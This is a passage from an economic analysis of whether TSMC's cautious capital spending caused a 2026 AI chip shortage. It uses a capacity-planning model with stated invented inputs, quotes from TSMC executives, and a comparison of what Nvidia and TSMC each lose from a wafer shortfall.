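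Nvidia has taken on a further risk by helping to finance its customers. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* mentions credit support for AI data centres, including up to $105 billion connected with an OpenAI campus in Ohio. If demand collapsed, Nvidia could lose sales, have to pay for unwanted parts and face claims under these guarantees at the same time. Wei said in July that TSMC does not finance its customers or their customers.

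TSMC doesn't carry the risk of the AI boom alone, but the commitments that would protect it are recent. To ease the 2026 shortage, TSMC would have had to start building factories by about 2023 or 2024, long before Nvidia's commitments reached their present size.

### Did TSMC's caution cause the shortage?

Chiam and colleagues think that TSMC was "caught flat-footed" because it raised its capital spending late in the AI boom. TSMC's financial policy fits this criticism. In April, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said that if TSMC does its job right, revenue will continue to grow faster than capital spending. A company with that aim will tend to build too little when demand grows unexpectedly fast.

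TSMC also has less to gain from spare capacity than Nvidia does. A standard formula for choosing capacity before demand is known shows why. Let g be the profit from one more wafer when demand is high enough to use it, and l the loss when the capacity for that wafer stands empty. The most profitable capacity K satisfies

P(demand ≤ K) = g/(g + l).

With the assumed costs above, TSMC gains $16,000 on a wafer it sells and loses $8,000 on one it could have made but didn't. It should build enough to cover demand with a probability of two thirds. For the two companies together, the gain also includes Nvidia's gross profit of $144,000, and the probability rises to 95%. If demand follows a normal distribution with an average of 100,000 wafers a month and a standard deviation of 30,000, the results are:

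| Who pays for unused capacity | Chance that capacity covers demand | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC alone | 67% | 113,000 |
| Nvidia pays half | 80% | 125,000 |
| Nvidia pays three quarters | 89% | 137,000 |
| The two companies plan as one | 95% | 150,000 |

The inputs are invented, and the last row is too high if memory or packaging runs out before wafers do. The first and last rows differ because TSMC pays for unused factory capacity, while Nvidia makes most of the profit when that capacity is used. This difference can arise even if TSMC makes no mistake and doesn't restrict supply on purpose. The middle rows show what Nvidia could achieve by sharing the risk.

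The idea that TSMC is deliberately limiting production is a poor explanation for the shortage. A monopolist limits output to charge more, but TSMC apparently charges far less than the wafers are worth to Nvidia, so it would mostly lose sales by holding back production.

TSMC's defence is that building too much capacity could ruin it. When an analyst asked Wei in January about fears of an AI bubble, he said he was "very nervous" and that investing carelessly would be a "big disaster". He had spent three or four months asking customers and cloud companies whether the demand was real, and had checked that the cloud companies could afford it. In July he said that developing a process, preparing the capacity and reaching high volumes takes more than five years.

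This is a good defence of the decisions TSMC made in 2023 and 2024. Its other markets were weak then, and according to Wei they did not bottom out until 2025, when accelerators still brought in less than a fifth of revenue. Starting a factory for AI customers in 2023 would have meant betting on forecasts that many people considered inflated.

It is less convincing for 2025, when the boom was already more than two years old. TSMC could have built more clean rooms and waited to order the equipment, which would have limited its losses if demand had fallen short. Wei said in April 2026 that TSMC was speeding up clean-room construction as well as equipment purchases, which suggests that more had been possible. Still, customers share the responsibility. Nvidia earned most of the profit from additional wafers and could have offered earlier to pay for unused capacity. Neither company has disclosed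 such an offer.

TSMC has also been inconsistent about the role of competition. In April an analyst asked whether it would invest more to stop customers from leaving for other foundries. Wei replied that TSMC plans around customer demand, not competitors. In July he said that TSMC considers the competition every time it thinks about the business. If the second answer is more accurate, progress at Intel and Samsung could lead TSMC to build more capacity, which would benefit Nvidia even if it kept all its production at TSMC.

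### Is a shortage the same as power?

TSMC also loses sales when it can't supply Nvidia, its largest customer. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026) stresses that supply, not demand, limited Nvidia's growth forecast for fiscal 2028. Some of the sales Nvidia missed would have brought TSMC more orders, although memory was also scarce.

Nvidia loses much more than TSMC when it can't get enough wafers. Suppose it gets 10,000 fewer a month than it could use, or 120,000 a year. Using the figures above, TSMC forgoes $3.6 billion in revenue and about $2.4 billion in gross profit. Nvidia forgoes about $23 billion in revenue and $17 billion in gross profit, and that gross profit is about seven times what TSMC forgoes. The side that loses less if negotiations fail can usually hold out longer.

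A shortage can also help Nvidia. Competing chip designers need the same wafers, so a large Nvidia reservation at TSMC limits how many accelerators they can sell. Nvidia might prefer a large share of a scarce supply to an abundant supply equally open to AMD and Google.

TSMC doesn't seem to want to keep its customers short of supply. Wei welcomed their use of Intel's packaging, which a supplier trying to keep them dependent would have discouraged.

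TSMC can decide which customers have to wait because it lacks the capacity to serve them all. Some of that leverage should weaken if the factories now under construction catch up with demand. Nvidia could then expect smaller price increases and get more wafers without another customer giving them up. It would still need TSMC for Feynman's compute dies, because that dependence comes from the design.
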